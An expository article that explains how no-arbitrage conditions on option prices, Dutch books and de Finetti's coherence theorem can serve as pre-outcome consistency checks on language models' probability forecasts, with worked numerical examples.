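# Option-price no-arbitrage conditions as coherence checks on AI forecasts

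## What option prices, bets and probability forecasts have in common

No-arbitrage conditions are inequalities that the prices of related financial contracts must satisfy, because otherwise a trader could profit without risk. They are best known from options, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the price of something at a later date. Since 2023, researchers have applied similar reasoning to the probabilities that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give for future events. This is useful because nobody can score a forecast about 2036 until 2036, and people may want to rely on it well before then. But a forecaster who answers one question about 2036 can usually answer several, and anyone can check today whether the answers are compatible.

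In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether forecasts were consistent across 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. For example, the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by 2036 cannot be smaller than the number by 2032. If a model's estimate for 2036 is lower than its estimate for 2032, at least one of them is wrong, although nobody can yet tell which.

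Probabilities allow the same kind of check. Suppose a model gives the Democratic and Republican candidates each a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. At most one of them can win, so the two probabilities cannot both be right. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and put it in financial terms. If the model had to trade at its own odds, an opponent could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrat wins and the other paying $1 if the Republican wins. The opponent would take in $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

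### Contracts, bets and scores

A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date, the maturity. Since the holder can take the gain in cash, a call is in effect a contract that pays the amount by which a quantity exceeds the strike at maturity, and nothing otherwise. For example, a call on a share with a strike of 100 and a maturity of 31 December pays 12 if the share ends the year at 112, and nothing if it ends at 95. The call price is what a buyer pays for this contract today.

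An event contract pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it does not. A contract on the event "the share ends the year above 100" pays 1 whether the share ends at 112 or 300. The same event can be put as an ordinary forecasting question of the form "will X exceed K at date T?", which we call a threshold question. Call prices and event contract prices carry closely related information. Someone who buys the call with strike 100 and sells the call with strike 101 receives 1 if the share ends at 101 or higher and nothing if it ends at 100 or lower, so the difference between the two call prices is close to the price of the event contract.

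An arbitrage is a set of trades that cannot lose money and may make some. If the call with strike 100 costs 5 and the call with strike 110 costs 7, a trader who buys the 100 call and sells the 110 call receives 2 today, and at maturity the 100 call always pays at least as much as the 110 call. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that the share ends above 100 and a 40% chance that it ends above 110 has made the same mistake. According to a theorem in *DYSANOS Generative Dynamic Smooth Arbitrage-free Non-parametric Option Surfaces* (2026), calls on one asset allow no arbitrage through trades fixed at the start exactly when their prices meet a few boundary conditions and no butterfly spread or calendar spread has a negative price. A butterfly spread is a combination of calls at three strikes whose payoff is never negative. A calendar spread is a later-dated call bought against an earlier-dated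 one at a comparable strike.

Philosophers and statisticians work with a close relative of arbitrage called a Dutch book, a set of bets at a forecaster's stated probabilities that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. If a ticket on each outcome pays 1 when that outcome occurs, anyone who buys both tickets at the model's probabilities spends 1.1 and gets back 1, a sure loss of 0.1.

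Such a model lacks coherence. A forecast set is the group of probabilities that one forecaster gives to logically related questions. It is coherent if at least one probability measure agrees with all of it. A probability measure assigns probabilities that are never negative, total 1, and add for events that exclude each other. In the example above, 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent, but 0.6 and 0.5 are not. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for finitely many events, a forecast set is coherent exactly when it allows no Dutch book.

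An arbitrage differs slightly from a Dutch book, which guarantees the trader a win. If a forecaster gives probability 0 to an event that could happen, a trader can get a ticket for free that pays 1 if the event happens. The trader cannot lose and might win 1, so this is an arbitrage. But the win is not certain, so there is no Dutch book, and the forecast may well be coherent. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, makes the general point that coherence is a weaker requirement than the absence of arbitrage.

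All of these checks can be done before the outcome is known, but the Brier score can only be calculated afterwards. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not. A coherent forecaster can still have a very poor Brier score. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) mentions a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against that forecaster, even though the forecast should be ignored.

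### Reading a probability as a price

A contract that pays $1 with probability 0.3 is worth 30 cents on average. People use this to infer probabilities from prices in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell event contracts. If a contract that pays $1 if some politician becomes president costs 3 cents, they take the market's estimate to be about 3%. The coherence test instead converts a stated probability into a price. Filbry and colleagues spell out the assumption behind this: a forecaster who gives an event probability *q* should be willing to buy a $1 contract on it at any price up to *q* dollars, and to sell it at any price from *q* dollars upwards.

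One objection is that a person's attitude to risk may well determine the price they accept for a single bet. De Finetti saw this difficulty, and his answer, which Maggis translates, was to imagine a bookmaker who must accept any bet on the same terms in either direction. Anyone can then take either side and combine bets on several events. If the bookmaker's prices break the rules of probability, a clever enough opponent can choose bets that guarantee a profit, whatever the bookmaker's attitude to risk.

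The bets are hypothetical when the forecaster is a language model, which has no money and takes no wagers, but the test still works. Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade on the forecasts they study, so the "profits" measure the degree of incoherence, not financial returns. In one case, they asked a model about a share's next daily return, scaled by its recent volatility. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. An imaginary trader who buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of a contract on the wide one gains about 0.011 whatever the return turns out to be. This is the arbitrage profit, the largest sure gain per unit of total stake, and it would be zero for a coherent set of forecasts.

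Paleka and colleagues give two reasons for measuring inconsistency in profit instead of just reporting that the forecasts are inconsistent. First, a graded measure shows how serious the inconsistency is. An election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next is inconsistent, but the fault is slight and hardly a reason to discard the model. Second, profit is a common unit for violations of different rules, so one can add them up and compare forecasters.

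Researchers can get probabilities from a model mostly by asking for them. Andrews and Sarkar told each model that it was a probabilistic forecaster, gave it 60 past daily returns of an unnamed share, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range, as a number between 0 and 1 to four decimal places. In their standard set-up, each question went to a fresh session so that the model could not see its other answers. The method works just as well for distant dates, even though those forecasts cannot be given Brier scores for years. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, the last in 2035, and found average arbitrage profits of 0.7 to 0.8% of the stake.

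Filbry and colleagues put related questions to models both in separate chats and within one conversation, and they note that the two procedures test different claims. Separate chats test whether a single probability measure could account for all the model's answers. One conversation tests the weaker claim that the model gives consistent figures when its earlier answers are available to it.

Nor is asking outright the only method. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compare three ways of finding how confident a model is in an answer:

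- ask the model to state the probability that its answer is correct;
- ask it whether the answer is true, and read off how much weight its internal next-word probabilities give to "True" as against "False";
- put the original question 16 times and count how often the same answer comes back.

The three can give very different figures for the same model and question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) denies that a language model has any single probability for an answer. Whether or not that is right, any coherence test partly measures the elicitation (the prompt, the grouping of the questions and the number of samples).

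### From the bookmaker to the chatbot

The philosopher Frank Ramsey used the argument from sure loss in 1926, and de Finetti developed it independently in an Italian essay of 1931 and a better-known French paper of 1937. The bookmaker comes from the 1931 essay. De Finetti called a person coherent if their probabilities gave competitors no way to win with certainty, and he described the calculus of probability as "the mathematical theory that teaches us to be coherent". He thought there were no objective probabilities for a forecaster to get right, so his theory relied heavily on coherence.

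In the 1970s, asset-pricing theorists, including Stephen Ross, separately developed the same mathematics in what became known as the fundamental theorem of asset pricing: a market offers no arbitrage if and only if some probability distribution makes every price equal to the expected payoff, adjusted for interest. Maggis quotes a later assessment that this is "just de Finetti's fundamental theorem of subjective probability, with discounting thrown in". Finance theorists seldom credited de Finetti, which Maggis attributes largely to his 1931 essay being in Italian and containing little formal mathematics. The probabilities implied by market prices reflect both what traders believe and what they charge for bearing risk, whereas a forecaster's stated probability is supposed to reflect belief alone.

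Researchers extended consistency checks to language models in 2023, out of concern about AI systems that outperform people. People can't grade the individual answers of a system that is better than any human judge, but they can still notice when its answers contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues tested chess engines, legal judgments and forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 this way, with a separate measure of error for each consistency rule. A year later, Paleka and colleagues replaced the separate measures with arbitrage profit. They also published 3,000 checks, built from 900 questions whose answers nobody will know until 2028.

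*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposed de Finetti's theorem as a general basis for testing and training models without outcome data, and the study of share returns by Andrews and Sarkar carried out the testing half. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) explicitly applied the fundamental theorem of asset pricing to systems that combine several models. In such a system, one model can give the Republican a 0.6 chance of winning while another gives the Democrat 0.6, so the combined forecasts are inconsistent even though each model's own forecasts are not. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, which requires an event's probability to equal the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Two of the seven came within about 2 percentage points on average. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*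 (Dragonevskiy, 2026) made the most ambitious proposal, which defines a model's understanding of a vocabulary by how little a limited class of traders could be sure of winning from the model. Dragonevskiy also trained small models against such traders.

### The question and the main answers

Option traders have a complete list of no-arbitrage conditions for the prices of calls on one asset, and a series of threshold questions about one quantity closely resembles a series of option contracts. Researchers disagree about whether these conditions can test an AI system's forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, and about what has gone wrong when a model fails them.

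Andrews would test every logical implication of a set of forecasts at once. If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent. Paleka and colleagues instead use ten selected rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. Rules of this kind fit questions on almost any subject, and each needs only a handful of answers. But an incoherent forecaster can pass them more easily. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation rule and some others. By the conditions they list, such a forecaster satisfies seven of the ten rules.

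One could also argue that coherence is too weak a standard, however thoroughly it is tested. A set of forecasts can satisfy every condition on the traders' list and still imply a 30% chance that a large company's share price triples by Friday. Andrews concedes that a model with terrible beliefs may meet all the axioms. On this view, a useful test must check that the implied distribution is plausible as well as that it exists.

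The last answer is that a model's replies may not be attempts to report a single probability measure, although a coherence test treats them that way. Matta and colleagues observe that a failed test shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, the method of asking doesn't report them faithfully, or both. Dragonevskiy adds a reason to expect failures. A model that has learned to imitate authors who disagree with each other may answer the same question differently depending on which author its style resembles. Each answer would then accurately imitate some author, but a trader could still profit from the difference between them.

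## How option price conditions become conditions on forecasts for one date

Every no-arbitrage condition on contracts that pay out on the same date comes from one rule. If a combination of contracts is certain to pay at least some amount, it must cost at least that amount, because otherwise a trader could buy it and keep the difference. Maggis proves that, for contracts with bounded payoffs, prices satisfy this rule exactly when they are coherent. Applying the rule means finding combinations of calls whose payoffs have a known minimum, then turning the resulting price conditions into statements about probabilities. The examples below assume a zero interest rate, so $1 at maturity costs $1 today.

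### The conditions on call prices

Let X be the value of a share at maturity and C(K) the price of a call on it with strike K. As the example of calls at 5 and 7 showed, a call with a lower strike must cost at least as much as one with a higher strike. A call with strike 90 never pays more than 10 above what a call with strike 100 pays, so it can cost at most 10 more. So as K increases, C(K) never rises, and it falls by at most the increase in K.

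The butterfly spread gives a further condition. A trader buys one call with strike 90, sells two with strike 100 and buys one with strike 110. This combination pays nothing if the share ends below 90 or above 110. In between, the payoff climbs to a peak of 10 at exactly 100 and then declines. It is never negative, so the price may not be negative either:

C(90) − 2C(100) + C(110) ≥ 0

The price must drop at least as much from strike 90 to 100 as from 100 to 110. A price curve with this property everywhere is convex, meaning it falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

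Suppose the share has a forward price of 100, the price traders agree today for delivery at maturity, and calls with strikes 90, 100 and 110 cost 14, 9 and 3. The prices drop by 5 and then by 6. Both drops lie between 0 and 10, so neither pair of neighbouring calls allows arbitrage on its own. But the butterfly costs 14 − 18 + 3 = −1. Anyone who buys it receives 1 today, cannot lose money later, and collects up to 10 more if the share ends near 100. If the last call cost 5 instead of 3, the butterfly would cost 1 and the arbitrage would be gone.

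The test cannot show which price is wrong. Any one of three changes would remove the arbitrage: raising the last call's price to 4, raising the first call's to 15, or lowering the middle call's to 8.5.

The forward price adds one more constraint. A share can't be worth less than zero, so owning it is like owning a call with strike 0. With a forward price of 100, the one-for-one condition means the call with strike 90 must cost at least 100 − 90 = 10.

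Roper (2010), in *Arbitrage Free Implied Volatility Surfaces*, gives the full list of no-arbitrage conditions for a market with a call at every strike. For a single expiry date, the price curve must be convex, approach zero at very high strikes, and stay between the share price and the larger of zero and the share price minus the strike. These conditions imply that prices never rise with the strike, because a convex curve that approaches zero cannot rise. Real markets quote only some strikes, so a trader must also check that prices don't rise from one strike to the next. All of these conditions are linear inequalities, so a computer can check them quickly. *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices* (2020) relies on this to correct sets of quotes that violate them.

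### Davis and Hobson's construction

Prices must satisfy these inequalities, and for a finite set of calls the inequalities are also sufficient. Davis and Hobson (2004) proved sufficiency, the harder part, in *The Range of Traded Option Prices* by building a distribution that reproduces the prices.

Their method starts by adding a strike of 0, where the call price is 100. The next step is to calculate how much the call price falls per unit of strike between each pair of neighbouring strikes. In the example, this rate is 86/90, or about 0.956, between 0 and 90, 0.5 between 90 and 100, and 0.6 between 100 and 110. The weight at strike 0 is 1 minus the first rate, and the weight at the top strike is the last rate. At each strike in between, the weight is the rate just below it minus the rate just above it. The weights always add up to 1.

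| Share at maturity | Weight if the 110 call costs 3 | Weight if the 110 call costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 90 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| 100 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 110 or more | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The weight at 100 is the price of a tenth of the butterfly. That position pays 1 if the share ends at exactly 100 and nothing if it ends at 90 or below, or at 110 or above. Its price therefore serves as a probability, so it cannot be −0.1.

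When the last call, with a strike of 110, costs 5, all the weights are acceptable, but the distribution still needs a point above 110. Without one, the 110 call would be worthless. Davis and Hobson therefore split the top weight between 110 and a higher point, chosen to give the 110 call the right price. If they split the 0.4 equally, 0.2 stays at 110 and 0.2 goes to 135, because 0.2 × 25 = 5. The other prices are then right as well. The 90 call, for example, pays 10 with probability 0.1, 20 with probability 0.2 and 45 with probability 0.2, which averages 14. The average final share price is 100.

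Other distributions fit the same prices, such as one that leaves a probability of 0.3 at 110 and moves 0.1 to 160. Passing the test means that at least one distribution fits, but there may be many that assign different probabilities to a very high share price.

Some coherent prices imply such bizarre distributions that no sensible trader would quote those prices. If the first two calls cost 14 and 9, the conditions allow any price for the third that is at least 4 and below 9. At a price of 8.9, the share can have at most a 1% chance of ending above 110, and its average value in those cases must be at least 1,000.

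Butterfly prices at closely spaced strikes can be used to estimate the whole distribution implied by call prices. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that the second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike gives the density of this distribution. For evenly spaced strikes, dividing the butterfly price by the square of the spacing approximates the density at the middle strike.

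In *Stock Market Insurance Prices, BL Skew, Conditional Marginal Utilities*, Breeden (2024) applies the method to the S&P 500. He splits the possible returns over the next year into seven ranges. He uses butterfly spreads to price $1 paid in each of the inner ranges, and spreads at either end to price $1 paid after a large fall or a large rise. He then scales all seven prices to add up to 1. He stops at strikes of 80% and 120% of the current index because Litzenberger had found, at Goldman Sachs, that extrapolating further often gave prices far from those in the market. Breeden's price for $1 paid after a large fall reached 63.2 cents in March 2020. That price includes what investors would pay for protection in a crisis, so it was not a forecast of a 63% chance of a large fall.

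### From call prices to threshold questions

A forecaster's probabilities correspond to the slope of the call price curve. The prices of calls with strikes 100 and 101 differ by roughly the probability that the share ends above 100. As the gap between the strikes shrinks, the price difference divided by the gap approaches the exact probability, so the threshold probability P(X > K) equals minus the slope of the call price at K. This relation is central to Roper's proof, where he adds 1 to the slope to get the probability that X is at most K.

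Each condition on call prices then turns into a simpler condition on probabilities:

| Condition on call prices | Condition on threshold probabilities |
|---|---|
| Prices do not rise with the strike | No probability is below 0 |
| Prices fall no faster than one for one | No probability is above 1 |
| No butterfly has a negative price | Probabilities do not rise with the threshold |

The rule that a call cannot cost more at a higher strike becomes the rule that threshold probabilities cannot be negative. For example, if calls with strikes 100 and 110 cost 5 and 7, the average threshold probability between 100 and 110 is −0.2. Nobody would state such a probability, so this condition seldom finds an error in a forecast. The butterfly condition is the useful one. It requires that threshold probabilities not rise with the level, since the share cannot be more likely to pass a higher level than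 a lower one. The example with prices of 14, 9 and 3 violates this condition because the threshold probability averages 0.5 between 90 and 100 and 0.6 between 100 and 110.

Threshold probabilities for one date need only one check, that they don't rise as the threshold rises. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the share ends above 90, 45% that it ends above 100, and 30% that it ends above 110. Together these questions distinguish four outcomes, called the atoms of the forecast set: 90 or below, between 90 and 100, between 100 and 110, and above 110. Subtracting neighbouring answers gives them probabilities of 30%, 25%, 15% and 30%. If the model had said 50% for the last threshold, the outcome between 100 and 110 would get −5%. With contracts that pay $1, a trader could then buy "above 100" for 45 cents and sell "above 110" for 50 cents, guaranteeing a gain of at least 5 cents. Dividing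 that by the total stake of two contracts gives an arbitrage profit of 0.025.

Contracts of this kind already trade on Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction market that Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) study in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*. One contract pays $1 if consumer prices rise by more than 2.5% over the year to a given month, and others use different thresholds. If the contract for 2.5% cost 60 cents and the one for 3% cost 35 cents, a payment of $1 for inflation between the two would be worth 25 cents. Getting a distribution from threshold contracts therefore requires taking differences only once, rather than twice as with option prices. Diercks and colleagues point out that Kalshi's contracts also cover quantities on which options data have not been available, such as GDP and unemployment. A model can also answer threshold questions about quantities that nobody trades.

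Applying the butterfly formula directly to threshold probabilities can wrongly flag a coherent forecast. Suppose X is normally distributed and the thresholds are two standard deviations below the mean, one below, and at the mean. The probabilities that X exceeds these thresholds are about 98%, 84% and 50%. They drop by 14 points and then by 34, so they fail the formula's convexity test even though they come from a valid distribution.

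Convexity becomes a separate check only when the model forecasts expected excesses. The expected excess over 100 is the average amount by which X ends above 100, counting zero when it ends below. It is the forecasting equivalent of a call price. A tester could ask a model for the expected excess over 90, 100 and 110 and apply the butterfly condition to the answers, as with call prices.

The tester could then compare the model's expected excesses with its threshold probabilities. Expected excesses of 14, 9 and 5 over thresholds of 90, 100 and 110 imply that the probability of ending above a threshold averages 50% for thresholds between 90 and 100, and 40% for thresholds between 100 and 110. The probability of ending above 100 must therefore lie between 40% and 50%. If the same model puts it at 55%, its answers are incoherent, even though its expected excesses are consistent with each other.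 This test would use more of the options theory than threshold questions alone, but it asks for an unfamiliar quantity, so a model might fail because it misunderstood the question.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding cannot put threshold probabilities out of order, because a number at least as large as another stays so when both are rounded to the same number of decimal places. Expected excesses, however, can fail the butterfly condition after rounding. For example, 14.4, 9.6 and 4.9 satisfy it, but rounding them to 14, 10 and 5 gives a butterfly price of −1. Rounding can also make checks that involve adding probabilities fail slightly. Andrews and Sarkar calculate that rounding answers to four decimal places can produce an arbitrage profit of at most 0.00005.

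Random error is a more serious problem. Barski and Wiśniewolski (2026), in *Implied volatility models without static arbitrage*, study models in which normally distributed random factors move a set of option prices from day to day. They prove that, under mild assumptions, such a model produces butterfly arbitrage with positive probability, along with violations of the other conditions, even when the starting prices satisfy every condition. Normally distributed factors have no upper or lower limit, so there is always some chance that they move prices far enough to break a condition. To avoid this, Barski and Wiśniewolski use random factors that stay within fixed bounds, and work out how large the factors' effects can be before prices break a condition.

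When a language model answers each threshold question in a separate chat, nothing ensures that its probabilities are in the right order. Suppose its answers scatter around coherent values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the coherent values for two neighbouring thresholds are 5 points apart, the answers will be in the wrong order about 12% of the time. If they are 1 point apart, this rises to about 41%. A tester can therefore make the same forecaster fail much more often by choosing thresholds that are closer together. It is safer to compare forecasters on the same thresholds, and to look at the size of the violations as well as how often they occur.

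### Adding a stated mean

Options traders can observe the forward price, which fixes the mean of the distribution implied by option prices. A forecaster who answers only threshold questions doesn't state a mean. If X cannot be negative, asking for the mean adds another check.

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that X ends above 50. Even if X is zero, its lowest possible value, in the other 10% of cases, its mean must be at least 0.9 × 50 = 45. A forecast mean of 40 is therefore inconsistent with the 90% forecast. At the model's prices, a trader could buy a contract that pays X dollars for $40 and sell fifty contracts that each pay $1 if X ends above 50, for 90 cents each or $45 in total, keeping the $5 difference. If X ends above 50, the trader owes $50 and receives more than $50. Otherwise, the trader owes nothing and receives X dollars.

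Several thresholds give a tighter bound. For a nonnegative quantity, the mean equals the area under the curve of threshold probabilities. Since this curve never rises, each answer sets a minimum for its height at all lower thresholds. If the model gives 90% for 50, 60% for 100 and 20% for 200, the mean must be at least

50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2 = 95.

There is no upper bound, because the 20% of outcomes above 200 could lie anywhere. But many quantities have a natural limit. If X cannot exceed 500, the same reasoning from above gives

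50 × 1 + 50 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.2 = 215,

and any stated mean outside the range from 95 to 215 is incoherent.

This check would suit forecasts of quantities such as the number of people affected by an epidemic, where a model may state both an expected total and the chances of passing various levels. It does not work for share returns or GDP growth unless there is a known lower limit, because a small chance of a very large negative value could make the mean arbitrarily low. The question must also ask explicitly for the mean, because a model might otherwise give its median or its most likely value, and the bound of 45 doesn't apply to a most likely value.

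### The two fundamental theorems

Davis and Hobson's construction is a special case of a result that probability theory and finance each have in their own form. The versions for finitely many outcomes can stand side by side:

| | De Finetti's theorem | Fundamental theorem of asset pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | A forecaster's probabilities, as prices of bets on events | Market prices of shares, options and other assets |
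| The trade that must not exist | One that gains in every outcome | One that costs nothing, never loses, and gains in at least one outcome |
| What exists when there is no such trade | A probability measure that agrees with every price | A probability measure that agrees with every price and gives every outcome a positive probability |

One half of each theorem is easy to prove. If a measure agrees with every price, then any combination of bets at those prices has an average gain of zero under that measure. A combination that gained in every outcome would have a positive average gain, so none exists.

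The other half needs some geometry. Each bet on whether it will rain tomorrow can be plotted as a point whose first coordinate is the bettor's gain if it rains and whose second is the gain if it stays dry. If the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 30 cents. Buying one gives the point (0.7, −0.3) and selling one gives (−0.7, 0.3). Other stakes fill in the straight line through those points. A sure gain would be a point in the upper right quarter of the plane, where both coordinates are positive, and the line never enters that quarter. The direction (0.3, 0.7) is at right angles to the line, and its coordinates are the probabilities of rain and dry weather.

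Suppose the forecaster also gives dry weather a probability of 0.8. Tickets on dry weather add a line in a different direction, so a bettor can combine the two kinds of ticket to reach any point in the plane, including the upper right quarter. For instance, selling one of each brings in $1.10 and costs $1 whatever the weather. No direction is at right angles to both lines, so no probability measure agrees with both answers.

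The same argument works with more outcomes. The available bets form a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the origin, and the sure gains form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the surface and the region do not meet, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat boundary between them. The direction at right angles to that boundary has no negative coordinates, and scaling them to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities. The example with calls at 14, 9 and 3 has no such boundary, because the butterfly is a sure gain.

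According to the survey *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Stephen Ross used this separation argument for the first precise version of the finance theorem. His version did not ensure that every outcome had a positive probability. Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska later added that guarantee for finitely many outcomes. The survey also credits Abner Shimony and John Kemeny, who worked on the logic of probability, with an earlier theorem about bets whose condition forbids any chance of a free gain, so the stricter requirement did not originate in finance. Nau and McCardle (1991) argue that no-arbitrage would be a better foundation for decision theory, game theory and market theory than the usual axioms about preferences.

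### A forecast of exactly zero

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that the two theorems differ when a forecaster gives probability 0 to something that could happen. In the rain example, the free ticket gives the point (1, 0), so the line of available bets runs along the edge of the upper right quarter without going inside. The direction at right angles to the line is (0, 1), which is a valid probability measure that gives rain probability 0. De Finetti's theorem allows this line because it rules out only lines that go inside the quarter, but the asset pricing theorem also rules out lines along the edge.

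De Finetti's standard seems better for testing AI forecasts. A model that reports four decimal places must write a chance of one in 50,000 as 0.0000, and a test that forbids zeros would penalize it for rounding. The stricter standard also requires the tester to decide which events are possible, which is easy for rain but much harder for a technology that nobody has built.

Davis and Hobson classify option prices without assuming in advance which outcomes are possible. If a call with strike 200 costs nothing, they count the price as consistent with no arbitrage, because there is a model in which the share never ends above 200. They use the term "weak arbitrage" for prices that fit no model even though no single trade is certain to profit.

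The running example produces a weak arbitrage if the calls with strikes 90, 100 and 110 cost 14, 9 and 9. If the share could end above 100, a trader can buy the 100 call and sell the 110 call. This trade costs nothing, never loses money, and pays out whenever the share ends above 100. If the share can't end above 100, the trader can sell the 100 call for 9, since it will never pay out. An arbitrage exists in either case, but a trader who doesn't know whether the share could end above 100 can't tell which trade to make.

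Davis and Hobson change the prices slightly to prove that no trade can guarantee a profit at the original prices. A guaranteed profit would remain after a small enough change, but lowering the last price from 9 to 8.9, 8.99 or 8.999 makes the prices arbitrage-free. As the last price approaches 9, the distributions that fit the prices put less and less probability on higher and higher values. At exactly 9, no probability remains for the high values, but the 110 call still costs 9.

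Such cases depend on whether probabilities must be countably additive, as most of modern probability theory assumes. Under countable additivity, the probabilities of an infinite sequence of exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. De Finetti required only finite additivity, which applies the same rule to finitely many events. In an example from Maggis, a forecaster assigns a value of 0 to a contract that always pays more than 0 and at most 1. Anyone who takes the contract for free is certain to gain, but the gain can be arbitrarily small, so there is no fixed positive amount that the forecaster is sure to lose. De Finetti's definition of a Dutch book requires such an amount, so the forecaster counts as coherent. To value the contract at 0, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the payment being below any given positive level, even though the payment is never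 zero. Only a measure that is finitely but not countably additive can do this.

These complications disappear when the quantity has a known upper limit. Suppose the share in the last example cannot end above 200. A trader can sell one 110 call for 9, then buy nine 100 calls and sell nine more 110 calls at no net cost, because both calls have the same price. If the share ends above 110, the nine pairs bring in 90, and the trader owes at most 90 on the first call. If it ends at 110 or below, the trader owes nothing on the first call and cannot lose on the pairs. The trader keeps the 9 in every case, so this is an ordinary Dutch book. Threshold questions avoid the problem even without an upper limit, because a finite number of them can distinguish only finitely many outcomes.

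## Where dates and risk premiums break the correspondence

The option conditions for a single date carry over to forecasts almost unchanged. A further condition, which compares contracts that expire on different dates, carries over much less well because it depends on being able to buy and hold the underlying asset, and nobody can do that with inflation or rainfall.

### Why later calls cost more

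Suppose the forward price of a share is 100 for both June and December, with a zero interest rate as before. A call with strike 100 costs 6 if it expires in June and 5 if it expires in December. A trader who sells the June call and buys the December call receives 1 today. If the share ends June at 100 or below, the trader owes nothing. If it ends June at 112, the trader owes 12, and can borrow a share, sell it for 112, pay the 12 and have 100 left. The December call then lets the trader buy a share for at most 100 to return to the lender. The trader keeps the 1 in every case. The two trades form a calendar spread, and its price of −1 allows an arbitrage.

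Forward prices usually differ between dates, so traders compare calls whose strikes are the same fraction of the forward price. If the forward price is 100 for June and 104 for December, a June call with strike 100 pairs with a December call with strike 104. Davis and Hobson divide every strike and call price by the forward price for its date, after removing interest. On this scale, the later call must cost at least as much as the earlier one. If every date has the same relative strikes, this requirement and the single-date conditions together rule out arbitrage.

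When the strikes differ between dates, traders have to combine calendar spreads with butterflies. Suppose the forward price is again 100 for both dates, a June call with strike 100 costs 9, and December calls with strikes 90 and 110 cost 12 and 4. Nobody quotes a December call with strike 100, but the butterfly condition would limit its price to at most 8, and the calendar condition would require at least 9. A trader can therefore sell the June call and buy half of each December call. *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices* gives a full list of such combinations. It also shows that, for a fixed number of dates, the number of checks need only grow in proportion to the number of options.

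Gatheral and Jacquier (2013), in *Arbitrage-free SVI volatility surfaces*, derive the calendar condition from the fact that, under the distribution implied by arbitrage-free prices, the share price divided by its forward price is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value, given what is known now, equals its current value. If the share stands at 112 in June, its average December value is also 112. A June call with a strike of 100 then pays 12. The December call with the same strike pays at least the share price minus 100, so it pays at least 12 on average. If the June call pays nothing, the December call cannot pay less.

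### Convex order

The calendar condition, applied at every strike, requires the distribution of the share price to spread out over time around a fixed mean. Mathematicians say that the later distribution is larger in convex order, which means that it has the same mean as the earlier one and at least as high an expected excess over every level.

Suppose a share's price will be 90 or 110 in June, with equal probability, and 80, 100 or 120 in December, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Both distributions average 100. The expected excess over 90 is 10 in June and 12.5 in December. Over 100 it is 5 for both dates, and over 110 it is 0 in June and 2.5 in December. The expected excess in December is at least as high as in June at every price level, so the December distribution is larger in convex order.

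Sherman, Stein and Blackwell proved around 1950 that, in such a case, fair moves can always turn the first distribution into the second. Here, a share at 90 can move to 80 or 100, and a share at 110 can move to 100 or 120, with equal probability in each case. Each move leaves the average unchanged, and together they produce the December distribution. If the two distributions were swapped, fair moves could not turn the first into the second, because a share at 120 in June would have to end at 90 or 110 in December, and no mixture of those averages 120.

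Kellerer's theorem covers a series of dates. If each distribution is at least as large in convex order as the one before, a single martingale has all of them as its distributions on those dates, and its next move depends only on its current value. Davis and Hobson use the earlier theorem to prove that their conditions are sufficient. They apply their single-date construction to each date, then link each date's distribution to the next with fair moves.

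### Quantities that nobody can hold

The arbitrage with the June and December calls required the trader to borrow a share in June and return it in December. A trader can't borrow and return inflation, or most of the other quantities that forecasters study, so no equivalent arbitrage exists for them.

Many of these quantities become less uncertain at later dates, so coherent forecasts of them can violate the calendar condition. A forecaster may think inflation next year is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, depending on an energy dispute, but expect the central bank to bring it to 3% by 2030. The expected excess over 3% is then 1 percentage point next year and zero in 2030. Similarly, a storm off the coast may bring 200 mm of rain this month or miss entirely, while next month reliably brings about 100 mm. A merging company may have 900 or 1,100 employees in March, depending on when one team transfers,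 but 1,000 in December either way.

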